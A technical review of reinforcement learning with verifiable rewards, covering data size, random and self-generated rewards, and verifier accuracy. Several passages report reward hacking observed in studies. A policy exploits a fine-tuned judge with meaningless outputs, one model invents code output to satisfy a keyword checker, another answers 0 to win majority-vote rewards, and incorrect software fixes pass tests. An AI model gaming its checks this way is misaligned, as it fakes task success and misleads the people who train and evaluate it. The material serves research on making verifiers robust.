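The strongest data-related argument for these methods may be that they can use questions a checker can't handle. Yu and colleagues found that, with a rule-based checker, training on general questions instead of mathematics questions raised the TheoremQA score from 50.3% to 52.2%. Replacing the checker with RLPR on the same general questions raised it to 55.4%. If checkable questions run out first, a developer who doesn't need a checker could keep adding data after one using RLVR had to stop. VeriFree loses much of this advantage because it discards every question with a long answer.

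## How the base model changes the value of more data

More training problems help a model only if it still has something to learn from them. In some experiments, reinforcement learning on 8 problems works about as well as on 2,048, while in others the model needs several hundred problems before it improves much. Most of this difference seems to come from what the base model learned in pre-training. Some models improve even when answers are rewarded at random, so gains from RLVR aren't always evidence that the model learned anything from the verifier.

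### Eight problems or two thousand

In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen and Llama models with GRPO on 8, 32, 64, 512 or 2,048 problems. The problems came from mathematics, science and two algorithmic puzzles that are rare in pre-training data. The mathematical Qwen models had been pre-trained on an extra trillion tokens of mathematics, while the Llama models had no comparable stage. For each model, they kept only problems it solved 1 to 15 times in 16 attempts, so that every problem could produce both successes and failures.

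Here, saturation is the first step at which the training reward reaches 99% of its highest value in the run. The table shows runs on 8 problems. The last column gives the largest training set's average lead on same-domain benchmarks at the step where the 8-problem run saturated. SCP-Hard is a set of 50 hard science problems, and Quantum Lock is one of the puzzles.

| Training domain | Model | Saturation step | Gain by that step | Lead of the largest training set |
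|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 302 | 29.7 points on MATH-500 | −1.1 points |
| Mathematics | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 55 | 10.8 points on MATH-500 | −0.9 points |
| Science | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 268 | 14.5 points on SCP-Hard | 1.1 points |
| Science | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 61 | 1.8 points on SCP-Hard | 5.1 points |
| Puzzles | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 150 | 8.3 points on Quantum Lock | −1.8 points |
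| Puzzles | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 29 | 10.1 points on Quantum Lock | 3.0 points |

For Qwen on mathematics and science, the number of training problems made almost no difference to accuracy in the same domain. Trained on 8 problems, Llama reached its maximum reward within about 60 steps and then stopped improving. It needed at least 512 training problems to improve meaningfully on new ones.

The last column doesn't show this for Llama on mathematics, because it compares the runs at step 55, when the 2,048-problem run had gone through its problems less than twice. The measure therefore doesn't capture the value of extra data for the models that need it most, those that saturate early.

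Every run used about 254,000 labelled rollouts (496 updates with 64 prompts and 8 rollouts per prompt), however many problems it trained on. A run on 8 problems made nearly 32,000 attempts at each, and a run on 2,048 made about 124. The flat curve for Qwen shows that it didn't need a variety of problems, but it may still have needed that many checked attempts.

Rahman and colleagues argue that the length of the phase before saturation determines how well a model generalises. The general-purpose Qwen2.5-1.5B only partly fits this claim. It saturated at step 170, well before the mathematical version, and gained less on science problems (7.0 points against 10.5). But it gained more on MATH-500, by 32.1 points in one of the paper's tables and 42.6 in another.

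Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 8 puzzles raised its MATH-500 score by 21.0 points. Eight puzzles can hardly have taught it competition mathematics, so the training must have brought out an ability it already had.

### One problem, repeated two million times

Training can work with as little as one problem. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on a single problem about the wind pressure on a sail. Its average score over six mathematics benchmarks rose from 17.6% to about 34%. Training on a single geometry problem instead raised it to 35.7%, and training on 1,209 problems raised it to 35.9%.

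Before training, the model already answered the sail problem with 12.7 in 57.8% of attempts. That answer is more accurate than the recorded one, 12.8. Wang and colleagues then changed the recorded answer. The scores below are each run's best on MATH-500.

| Training | MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| None | 36.0% |
| Sail problem, recorded answer 12.8 | 74.8% |
| Sail problem, more accurate answer 12.7 | 73.4% |
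| Sail problem, wrong answer 4, which the model sometimes gives | 57.0% |
| Sail problem, wrong answer 929725 | 64.4% |
| Sail problem, no reward, only a bonus for varied output | 63.4% |
| 1,209 problems with their recorded answers | 75.2% |

The model essentially never answers 929725, so every attempt earned zero and the reward provided no training signal. The run still gained 28 points, compared with 39 when training used the recorded answer. Its gain came from the bonus for varied output, which was part of the standard training setup.

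Much of this gain probably came from the model learning to finish its answers. On one test equation, the untrained model repeated the question, then wrote a stray word over and over, and never gave an answer. Wang and colleagues attribute a large part of the improvement to fixing format problems like this, whether the model was trained on one problem or the full set. The remaining 10 points or so depended on the reward, and rewarding the wrong answer 4 worked less well than giving no reward.

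Accuracy on the single training problem approached 100% within 100 steps, but test accuracy kept rising. With the geometry problem, average test accuracy rose by 9.9 points between steps 500 and 2,000. By step 2,000, the model had attempted that problem about two million times. Late in training on the sail problem, the model's reasoning on that problem turned into multilingual gibberish mixed with the correct calculation, but its answers to test problems stayed readable.

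Rahman and colleagues found much smaller gains after saturation, possibly because they didn't use a bonus for varied output. Without that bonus, Wang and colleagues also saw little improvement after about step 150.

*One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) reports that training on one well-chosen mathematics problem improved scores in physics, chemistry and biology, and that a specially written problem combining several subjects worked better.

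Other models benefit less from a single problem. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct improved from 17.5% to only 19.0% with one problem and 19.8% with 1,209. A small Qwen model already trained on R1's traces scored 60.9% on one competition benchmark before further training, 71.6% after training on one problem and 80.6% after training on 1,209. More problems helped this model, perhaps because it could already set out its reasoning and had less to gain from fixing its format.

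### Rewards assigned at random

If training mostly brings out existing skills, the reward may not need to be correct. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and gave each attempt a random reward. Its MATH-500 score rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points with correct rewards. According to *Checking the Checkers*, Llama and OLMo 2 models improved little or got worse with random rewards, and Qwen's gains largely disappeared on AIME 2025.

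Random rewards shouldn't favour any kind of answer on average, so Shao and colleagues point to clipping in GRPO as the source of the improvement. With a typical setting, an update stops raising a token's probability once it is 20% above its old value, and stops lowering it once it is 20% below. A token with a probability of 0.9 can't rise by 20%, because probabilities can't exceed 1, so clipping limits only its decreases. Since random rewards push the probability up and down equally often, it drifts upwards. Clipping can therefore strengthen whatever the model already tends to do.

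One such habit in Qwen is writing short pieces of code while reasoning, which is associated with higher accuracy. Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5* reports that the share of answers containing code rose from about 65% to over 90% under random and other uninformative rewards. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues found a similar drift in a much simpler setting with two equally good actions. GRPO moved towards the action the starting model preferred, while REINFORCE did not.

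Another explanation is that Qwen had seen the test problems in training. *Checking the Checkers* notes that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a benchmark without this contamination, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) argues that uninformative rewards switch the model from reasoning to retrieving memorized answers.

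Contamination can't be the whole explanation, however. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, used newly generated arithmetic problems and saved copies of OLMo-2-7B from different points in its pre-training:

- After 34 billion tokens, neither correct nor random rewards helped, with average gains of about half a point.
- After 3.9 trillion tokens, at the end of general pre-training, correct rewards raised accuracy by an average of 79.5 points from 2.5%. Random rewards added 4.3.
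- After another 5 billion tokens of selected, more task-focused text, random rewards added an average of 26.8 points to a starting accuracy of 13.5%.

Four of the eight random-reward runs at the last of these points reached between 59% and 77.5%, and they account for most of the average. The average effect of random rewards also varied widely across twelve copies from this later stage, from a loss of 11.8 points to the gain of 26.8, and only three gained more than 10 points.

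*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes the clipping explanation and proposes that random rewards do less damage to stronger models because they produce fewer wrong attempts to reinforce. To test this, Mao and colleagues trained an earlier and a later copy of a model on the same attempts with the same random rewards. When the later copy had written the attempts, it gained 13.7 points on average, while the earlier copy gained 2.9. Since the attempts and rewards were identical, the difference must come from the copies themselves.

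They also replaced the questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem step by step. In the best of 32 runs with random rewards, accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, no run exceeded 23%. The model apparently needed only a cue for which of its existing behaviors to use, although the best run exaggerates the typical effect.

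### Weak baselines

Part of the improvement in these experiments may come from underestimating the untrained model's performance. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu (2025), in *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims*, checked seven papers, including those on random rewards and training with one problem. The papers reported much lower scores for the untrained models than standard evaluations did, and some trained models scored lower than their untrained versions did when measured correctly. Better prompts, sampling settings and answer extraction could have produced those gains without training.

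One cause, according to *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), is that Qwen's official chat template, which marks where the user's message ends and the reply begins, sharply lowers the scores of Qwen base models. When training teaches a model to handle the template, the higher scores look like better reasoning. In *Mirage or Method?* (2026), Wu, Wang and colleagues therefore ask when such surprising results hold and examine how well the model's existing abilities match the task.

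Some effects remain despite these doubts. OLMo-2 gained nearly 80 points from correct rewards and about 4 from random ones. Both runs started from the same model with the same prompt, so format alone can't explain the difference.

### What a flat curve means

A flat RLVR curve could mean that the model has nothing more to learn from the verifier, or that the training only brings out an existing skill, which takes very few problems. These explanations predict different results when RLVR is compared with training on demonstrations. With a well-prepared base model, RLVR accuracy jumps after a few problems and then stays level, so the gap can only narrow as accuracy from demonstrations improves. With a less prepared model, RLVR accuracy starts low and keeps rising with the number of problems, so the gap may widen.

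This could explain some of the conflicting trends in earlier experiments. Setlur and colleagues saw the advantage of training with a verifier grow on Llama models, while Hu and colleagues saw SFT pull ahead on a Qwen model whose training reward soon levelled off. But GRPO gained more from added data in Yu and colleagues' experiments, which also used Qwen models. The studies differ in too many other ways to tell whether this explanation is right.

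A better comparison would include both a run with random rewards and the base model with a careful prompt at every data size. In Shao and colleagues' experiment, correct rewards raised the MATH-500 score by 29.1 points, only 7.7 more than random rewards did. That difference is a fairer estimate of what correctness judgements contributed than the full 29.1 points.

Starting accuracy isn't enough to predict which kind of curve a model will follow. Two copies of OLMo-2 started at 3.5% on Mao and colleagues' arithmetic problems, but their best runs with the same correct rewards reached 8.5% and 55%. Anti-concentration, which concerns how often the base model produces good attempts, may therefore leave out part of what makes a model trainable.

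### Learning from wrong answers

The harm done by wrong labels also depends on the base model. Rahman and colleagues took some of their 2,048 problems and replaced the reference answer to each with the model's most common wrong answer. This is a harsher test than using random numbers, because the model often gives that wrong answer and is rewarded for it, but would rarely produce a particular random number.

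Most models did almost as well with up to 30% of the labels wrong as with all of them right. On mathematics and science, Qwen kept its gains even with 70% of the labels wrong. Llama got worse on those subjects once 50% were wrong, as did Qwen on the puzzles. Llama's training reward on mathematics was nearly the same however many labels were wrong, so it learned to give wrong answers about as easily as right ones.

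If a model gains mostly by using skills it already has, the labels have little influence, whether they are right or wrong. Wrong labels do affect a model that must learn something new from the reward, so Qwen's tolerance of them does not show that accurate verifiers are unnecessary.

### Rewards from the model's own outputs

Self-generated rewards don't use reference answers. Suppose the model attempts the baker's problem four times and answers 18, 18, 78 and 16. A majority-vote reward gives 1 to each attempt that answered 18 and 0 to the others. If 78 had been the most common answer, the attempts that gave it would have earned the reward instead.

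Other methods reward confidence. Self-certainty measures how far the model's probabilities for the next token are from giving every token the same chance,

$$r(x,y) = \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} D_{\text{KL}}\big(U \,\|\, \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)$$

where U is the uniform distribution over all tokens and |y| is the length of the attempt. An entropy reward is higher when the probabilities are less spread out, so it also favours confident text.

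He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, show why such rewards can help at first and do harm later. If p is the probability that the model gives the majority answer, the best response to one round of majority-vote rewards changes it to

$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + (1-p)}$$

where β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the previous model. With β = 1 and a starting probability of 40%, three such rounds give 64%, 83% and 93%. Real updates move only part of the way, but in the same direction. Nothing in the formula depends on whether the majority is right, so the model becomes more certain of whatever it already preferred.

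Training a model on 25 problems one at a time with an entropy reward changed whether its most likely answer was right in only three cases. In the other 22, it only made the model more confident.

On He and colleagues' benchmarks, models trained with majority-vote rewards did as well as or better than those trained with rewards based on correct answers early in training. Later, their answers to the same question agreed more and more often, but accuracy fell. How long the gains lasted depended heavily on the base model.

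| Model | Reward | What happened | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Majority vote | Failed by step 40 | He and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Majority vote | Rewards almost always wrong by step 200 | He and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5-3B, science | Majority vote | Early gains, then collapse after 500 steps | Rahman and colleagues |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | Most stable settings found | Collapse at around 1,000 steps | He and colleagues |
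| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, mathematics | Self-certainty | Collapse after about 200 steps | Rahman and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, mathematics | Majority vote | Stable throughout the run | Rahman and colleagues |

The 3-billion-parameter Qwen model made its answers agree by giving 0 as the final answer. In one attempt at a chemistry problem, it correctly calculated that the solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, then answered 0. It also solved a physics problem correctly in its reasoning, then answered 0. All the attempts at each problem ended in 0, so they all earned the full reward.

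Other rewards failed differently. Rewarding the probability of the whole text produced very short answers, because every extra token lowers that probability. Entropy rewards encouraged repetition, because repeated text is easy to predict.

Training with majority-vote rewards becomes less stable with more data. He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with these rewards for 600 steps on sets of 32 to 16,384 problems. Training stayed stable with 32 or 128 problems, but with 512 or more, the model learned to earn rewards with wrong answers. The researchers think a small set changes the model only locally. Training on 32 problems improved results on other benchmarks even when nearly all the majority answers were wrong, which is further evidence that the gains come from skills the model already had.

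A correct verifier doesn't have this limit, so its advantage over a self-generated reward should grow with the number of problems. With a strong model and a small dataset, there may be little advantage. In *SARL* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), Qwen3-4B's average score on four mathematics benchmarks rose from 64.5% to 71.1% with majority voting, 71.5% with an entropy-based reward and 71.7% with a reward based on correct answers. Qwen3-4B already reasoned well before this training, and the study tested no other model.

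The time before collapse can also be used to test how much a base model is likely to gain from ordinary RLVR. Across seven models, those that took longer to collapse under majority voting gained more. The test used less than a fifth as many tokens as full training and needed no reference answers.

### Preparing a weaker model

Rahman and colleagues propose that Llama learns so little from a few problems because its reasoning is less faithful than Qwen's, meaning that what it writes less often supports its final answer. On mathematics, many of Llama's correct answers came after reasoning that didn't justify them. A model like this can learn to give the right answer to a training problem without learning a method that works on other problems. A lack of variety in Llama's attempts is an unlikely explanation, because they found that its attempts varied more than Qwen's.

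The evidence for this is weaker outside mathematics. In science, nearly all of the models' reasoning was faithful, and on the puzzles Qwen and Llama had similar rates of faithful reasoning. Only a combined measure, the variety among faithful attempts, matched the ranking of the models in all three domains. Another language model made these judgements. It mostly agreed with two other judges, but the researchers checked only a small sample by hand.

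Their test of a remedy is more convincing. They started from the base version of Llama-3.2-3B and gave one copy 52 billion more tokens of mathematical pre-training. They then used SFT on 43,500 mathematics problems, with either full reasoning traces or only the final solutions, and trained every version with GRPO using 8 problems, labels that were 70% wrong, or majority-vote rewards.

Only SFT on reasoning traces led to substantial gains with 8 problems or majority voting. Extra pre-training made those gains much larger, and the combination also did best with mostly wrong labels, where traces without extra pre-training weren't enough. Extra pre-training followed by SFT on solutions alone gave modest gains with mostly wrong labels and failed in the other two settings. The traces also made the model's reasoning more faithful, as the explanation predicts, but they contained almost four times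 as many tokens as the solutions, so the amount of text may have contributed.

The traces came from an OpenThoughts dataset, so a stronger reasoning model had written them. Training on these demonstrations enabled Llama to learn from a handful of problems with a verifier. If a study starts from such a model and finds that verified data is very efficient, it has not counted the demonstrations used to train the model.

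### New abilities or existing ones

RLVR might teach models to solve problems they couldn't solve before, or it might only make them more reliable on problems they could already solve occasionally. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this with pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. On mathematics, programming and visual problems, RLVR models solved more than their base models with one attempt, but the base models solved more with many attempts.

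An invented example with two problems shows how this can happen.

| | Problem A, one attempt | Problem B, one attempt | Average with one attempt | Average with 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 30% | 2% | 16% | 99.7% |
| After RLVR | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

Training almost triples average accuracy but removes the rare successes on problem B. Yue and colleagues also found that the base models could already produce the kinds of solutions the trained models wrote. They conclude that the base model sets the limit on what RLVR can achieve, while distillation can add new methods from the teacher. This fits Alibaba's results with Qwen3.

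Researchers who replied have questioned how general this is. Rahman and colleagues found that pass@k usually rose along with single-attempt accuracy before saturation. After training on 8 mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B gained 7.3 points on AIME 2024 with one attempt per problem and 16.7 points with 16 attempts, so it wasn't just becoming more reliable on the same problems. But 16 attempts may be too few for the base model to catch up, and fixing the format of its answers would raise both figures.

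*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning can go beyond the base model if it follows a curriculum. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) attributes the effect of reinforcement learning to a few decisions that the base model would not make. On this view, the base model could write nearly every step of a solution but would make the wrong decision at some important point.

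Pass@k is an imperfect measure of ability. On multiple-choice questions, for example, almost any model will pick the right option at least once given enough attempts.

"Elicitation" also covers two different situations. Qwen2.5-Math-7B made most of its MATH-500 gains with random rewards, so more verified problems could add little. An OLMo-2 checkpoint from the end of general pre-training learned the arithmetic problems well with correct rewards but barely improved with random ones. It must have already had much of the necessary skill, but used it reliably only after training with correct rewards. So a verifier can still help a lot even when the base model limits what RLVR can achieve.

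## How accurate the verifier must be

The OLMo-2 checkpoint could learn arithmetic from correct rewards because its verifier made no mistakes. Most verifiers sometimes accept wrong answers (false positives) or reject correct ones (false negatives). The rate of these errors matters, but less than whether the model can learn to produce the answers that the verifier gets wrong.

### Mostly wrong rewards from a 95% accurate verifier

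Suppose a model solves a hard problem in 2% of its attempts, and the verifier accepts every correct solution but also 5% of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 attempts, the verifier accepts all 20 correct solutions and 49 of the 980 wrong ones. It judges 95% of the attempts correctly, yet 71% of the solutions it accepts are wrong. On a problem the model solves half the time, the same verifier would accept 500 correct solutions and 25 wrong ones, so only 5% of the accepted solutions would be wrong.

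A system that samples until the verifier accepts an answer would be right only 29% of the time on the hard problem, no matter how much computation it used. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), a study of incomplete software tests, cites earlier work that found this kind of limit.

Reinforcement learning copes better, because it also learns from the attempts that the verifier rejects. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analysed GRPO with random verifier errors. In their model, the direction of learning depends only on the sign of

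$$J = \text{TPR} - \text{FPR}$$

where TPR is the share of correct solutions that the verifier accepts and FPR is the share of wrong ones. Here J is 1 − 0.05 = 0.95, so training still moves towards correct solutions. A wrong attempt has a 5% chance of earning a reward, which is below the average of 6.9%, so training makes wrong attempts slightly less likely overall.

The errors do slow training down. The average difference in advantage between a correct attempt and a wrong one is J/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the reward. For the hard problem, the formula gives these values:

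| Verifier | Attempts that earn a reward | σ | J/σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 2.0% | 0.14 | 7.1 |
| Rejects 5% of correct solutions | 1.9% | 0.14 | 7.0 |
| Accepts 5% of wrong solutions | 6.9% | 0.25 | 3.7 |

The false positives roughly halve the speed of learning, while the false negatives hardly matter. Once the model solves the problem 98% of the time, this reverses, and the false negatives cause most of the harm.

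Rad and colleagues tested the theory by training a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to write Python with randomly flipped rewards. Accuracy rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative. According to *Checking the Checkers*, accuracy at J = 0.3 reached 16.0% when most errors were false negatives and 14.6% when most were false positives, compared with 20.8% without errors. The theory predicts that all three runs will eventually reach the same accuracy, but the runs were too short to show this.

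### Errors that a model can learn to repeat

Real verifier errors usually follow a pattern. Suppose the 49 wrong solutions all use the same faulty method, and the verifier accepts it every time. The faulty method then gets the same reward as a correct solution, and the model already uses it more than twice as often. In Rad and colleagues' model, when several kinds of solution get the same reward, GRPO converges on the one that was most common at the start. Training would therefore converge on the faulty method, even though the verifier's initial error rates are the same as before.

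Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* by adding errors to an exact checker for sums of decimal numbers. Random errors mostly delayed learning. Rejecting correct answers in a particular format had the same effect, because the model learned to avoid that format. Accepting answers that were close to correct stopped progress early. By about step 50, nearly every attempt earned a reward, so the model had little left to learn from.

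*Checking the Checkers* also reports training with a checker that accepted any output containing a chosen word. When the word was "Certainly", the model learned to open with it and then did mostly sound arithmetic, reaching a final accuracy of 64.3%. When the word was "python", the model learned to write code and then invent the code's output, and its final accuracy was 0.6%. Training with an exact checker gave 85.6%.

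The checker's initial error rate didn't predict these outcomes, and training could collapse even when the checker accepted very few wrong answers at first. The survey reports that the damage depended on how often the trigger appeared at the start and how much extra reward it brought. A trigger that worked only half the time brought too little extra reward to be worth exploiting.

### Why best-of-N can get worse

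Best-of-N picks the solution that the verifier scores highest, so drawing more samples raises the chance of including a wrong solution with a high score. Cobbe and colleagues found that performance with their 6-billion-parameter verifier improved up to about 400 samples per problem and then got worse. They suggest that such wrong solutions caused the decline. Their verifiers also worked well when much smaller than the generator, which suggested to them that the verifiers relied on fairly crude cues.

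An invented example shows how accuracy can rise and then fall. A model solves a problem in 2% of attempts, and the verifier is perfect except that one attempt in 1,000 is a wrong solution that it scores higher than any correct one.

| Samples (N) | Accuracy with an exact verifier | Accuracy with the flawed verifier |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18% | 18% |
| 100 | 87% | 79% |
| 150 | 95% | 82% |
| 400 | almost 100% | 67% |
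| 1,000 | almost 100% | 37% |

Up to about 150 samples, drawing more mainly raises the chance of including a correct solution. Beyond that, almost every set already has one, and extra samples mainly raise the chance of including a deceptive solution that fools the verifier. Sampling leaves the frequency of the deceptive solution at one in 1,000, whereas reinforcement learning would make it more common each time it was rewarded.

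### Strict rules and gullible judges

Programs that compare answers err mostly by rejecting correct ones. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested three widely used mathematics checkers. More than 99% of the answers the checkers accepted were correct, but they rejected 14% of correct answers on average and 22% on a harder dataset. They rejected a larger share of correct answers from stronger models, because those models solve harder problems, whose answers are more difficult to match.

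A checker that rejects correct answers can waste additional data. Using a rule-based checker, Huang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B to an average of 55.0% on six mathematics benchmarks, only 1.8 points above an earlier model trained on a tenth as much data, with easier problems. When a small language model also rechecked every answer that the rules rejected, the average rose to 57.3%, more than doubling the lead over the earlier model. Training for longer with the rules alone didn't reach that score.

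Next, they fine-tuned the small model to make it a better judge. It now accepted 62% of the correct answers that the rules had rejected, up from 49%, and its precision improved too. But after about 450 training steps, the policy began producing certain meaningless outputs that the judge accepted. The training reward rose sharply, while the reward according to GPT-4o, which served as a reference judge, fell steeply. Even the best checkpoint from this run averaged only 55.6%, so fine-tuning had made the judge a worse source of rewards even though it was more accurate on a fixed test set.

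The reward from a different verifier, which gave its verdict without written reasoning, stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's throughout training. Huang and colleagues think written reasoning gives the policy more to manipulate. The small model had also accepted many meaningless outputs before fine-tuning, but the policy never exploited this, perhaps because it was too weak to find those outputs.

Software tests can also accept wrong answers, because they check only some of what a program should do. *Checking the Checkers* reports that an automated attacker found a known-incorrect fix that passed the tests for 28.5% of sampled tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs. Such gaps aren't always harmful. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, incomplete tests inflated the training reward by about 8 points but hardly changed accuracy on new problems, and false positives didn't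 become more common over 800 steps.

### How learned verifiers improve with data

*SWE-Lego* (Tao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured how more training data affects a verifier for software repairs. The verifier reads a record of everything the model did to fix a bug, then estimates the chance that the fix works. One version was trained on about 6,000 of these records and another on 18,000, of which 5,000 were successful and 13,000 were not. An 8-billion-parameter model fixed 42.2% of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified with one attempt. Using the verifier to choose among 16 attempts raised this to 47.6% with the smaller training set and 49.6% with the larger one.

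Tripling the data increased the benefit of the verifier from 5.4 points to 7.4. The difference between the two versions also grew with the number of attempts, as we would expect if more labels removed some of the errors that a larger search exposes. But we can't tell from two data sizes where the improvement would level off.

The verifier's design mattered at least as much. With the same 18,000 records, a verifier that scored by the probability of the word "yes" reached 49.6%, compared with 46.8% for one with a separate scoring layer. A publicly available 32-billion-parameter scoring-layer verifier reached only 44.0%, and did worse as the number of attempts increased. Tao and colleagues call the yes-or-no design "generative", while Huang and colleagues use that word for verifiers that write out their reasoning first, so their preferences for different types don't conflict.

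A larger model may also need a larger verifier. Verifiers with 8 and 30 billion parameters did about equally well on attempts by the 8-billion-parameter model. On attempts by a 32-billion-parameter model, the larger verifier reached 58.8% and the smaller one 56.6%, possibly because a stronger model makes subtler mistakes.

*Aletheia* (Venkatkrishna, Paul and Gurevych, 2026) kept the amount of data fixed and varied how the verifier learned from it. The verifier had to pick the only fully correct program from a set of two to five. The full recipe was GRPO, in which the verifier reasoned at length, made new judgements throughout training and learned from both its right and its wrong verdicts. Its average accuracy was 44.4% with 1.5 billion parameters and 80.5% with 14 billion, compared with 32.1% for guessing. The table shows how many points each change to the recipe lowered accuracy.

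| Change to the recipe | Loss at 1.5B | Loss at 14B |
|---|---|---|
| Short reasoning instead of long | 9.0 | 26.3 |
| A fixed set of judgements instead of fresh ones | 23.3 | 6.7 |
| Learning only from correct verdicts | 12.1 | about 12.6 |

The small verifier depended most on fresh judgements. When trained on a fixed set, it gave a readable answer only 43% of the time. The large verifier depended most on long reasoning, and training it on a fixed set took about a fifth of the resources needed for the full recipe. The comparison of reasoning lengths is less controlled than the others because the short-reasoning verifiers started from a different model.

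Even the best verifier was less accurate when a wrong program was nearly right. It picked the right program 88.0% of the time when the alternatives failed at least half their tests, but only 66.8% of the time when the best alternative passed 70% to 90% of its tests. Nearly correct programs will also become more common as the model improves. Because all the labels came from running tests, any gaps in the tests carried over to these learned verifiers.

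### The gap between generating and verifying

A learned verifier is useful only if it recognises correct answers more reliably than the model produces them. In *Mind the Gap*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measure this with the generation–verification gap, the gain in accuracy from keeping only the answers a verifier favours. If three of five answers are correct and the verifier accepts two of them and one wrong answer, accuracy rises from 60% to 66.7%, a gap of 6.7 points. Dividing this by the 40 points of possible improvement gives a relative gap of 17%.

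They had Qwen-2 models score one another's answers to GSM8K problems. These are the gaps in percentage points:

| Model that answers | 0.5B verifier | 7B verifier | 72B verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 0.6 | 5.1 | 21.6 |
| 7B | −1.4 | 2.0 | 5.3 |
| 72B | −3.1 | 1.0 | 2.3 |

A stronger verifier helps more, but it has less to correct when the answering model is also strong. The smallest verifier made the larger models' results worse. When models checked their own answers with a suitable method, the relative gap grew roughly in proportion to the logarithm of pre-training compute. The absolute gap showed no such trend, because stronger models make fewer mistakes to remove.

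The gap also depends on the task. On factual questions, it was below one point at every model size, probably because recognising a fact takes the same knowledge as recalling it. On small Sudoku puzzles, filtering raised the 72-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 8.8% to about 26%, while smaller Qwen-2 models gained nothing. Checking a Sudoku grid is in principle much easier than solving one, but the model must still be capable of checking it.

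Song and colleagues then trained Qwen-1.5 models repeatedly on their own filtered answers. The gap almost disappeared within two or three rounds at every model size. When given many attempts, the models also solved fewer problems than before, perhaps because the filtering had removed rare correct answers. A model that checks its own answers can therefore exhaust what it can learn from its verifier quite quickly, as happened with majority-vote rewards.

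### Accurate rewards that teach slowly

Even a verifier that never ranks a wrong answer above a right one can train a model slowly. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that reinforcement learning is slow if the rewards for the model's likely outputs barely differ. The paper defines accuracy as how often a reward model puts two outputs in the right order, so accuracy doesn't measure how far apart their rewards are.

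Suppose a model is right half the time. One reward model gives 1 to correct answers and 0 to wrong ones, while another gives 0.51 and 0.50. Both are perfectly accurate, and best-of-N would work equally well with either. But the variance of the reward is 0.25 for the first and 0.000025 for the second. The minimum training time in the theorem scales as the variance to the power −1/3, so a ten-thousandfold drop in variance makes that minimum about 22 times longer.

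GRPO would correct this example because dividing by the standard deviation enlarges small differences in reward. It can't help when every attempt in a group gets the same reward. With 0/1 rewards, the reward variance depends on the success rate. For an exact checker, it is 0.25 on a problem the model solves half the time, but only 0.02 on one it solves 2% of the time. The same checker can therefore work well for training one model and poorly for another.

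Razin and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter language model to follow general instructions. They put all the reward models on the same scale so that their variances could be compared. Training with a perfectly accurate reward model that had low variance improved the true reward more slowly than training with reward models that ranked the language model's outputs correctly only 59% to 66% of the time. For the first couple of passes through the data, one of these less accurate reward models worked better than training on the true reward itself. With longer training, the gains from inaccurate reward models levelled off sooner and could reverse.

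High reward variance isn't enough either. In the example with 5% false positives, the errors more than triple the variance, from 0.02 to 0.064, yet they slow learning down. A developer who only wants to choose among finished answers can focus on accuracy, but training a model also requires rewards that distinguish among the answers it currently writes.

### When more data repairs a verifier

More labelled solutions can correct a learned verifier's mistakes, but training the model on more problems and rollouts doesn't correct them and makes it more likely to produce an attempt that fools the verifier. If one attempt in 100,000 fools the verifier, a run with 10,000 rollouts has about a 10% chance of producing such an attempt. A run as long as DeepSeek-R1-Zero's, with 5.3 million rollouts, would produce about 53, even if training never made them more common. On a hard problem, each might be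 the only rewarded attempt in its group, so GRPO would reinforce it strongly.

New labels help most when they come from a trusted source and cover what the model is writing now. *Checking the Checkers* fine-tuned judges on outputs known to fool them. Across ten runs, the average number of false positives during GRPO fell from 655 to 42, and none of the runs that had collapsed because of false positives did so again. But a new search found outputs that fooled the repaired judges 9% to 31% of the time. The labels had fixed the known errors, but the judges would need more labels as the model changed.

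The survey also describes a test in which Egashira and colleagues' model received rewards from the exact checker on some training steps. Using it on every tenth step was enough to turn the plateaus into delays, but it had to be used on every second step to prevent a collapse. More training doesn't reduce errors in hand-written rules, reference answers and test suites, so someone has to find and correct them. This can be quick if the errors are concentrated in a few places. In one set of programming problems, repairing the 18 worst test suites removed about half of the expected false positives.

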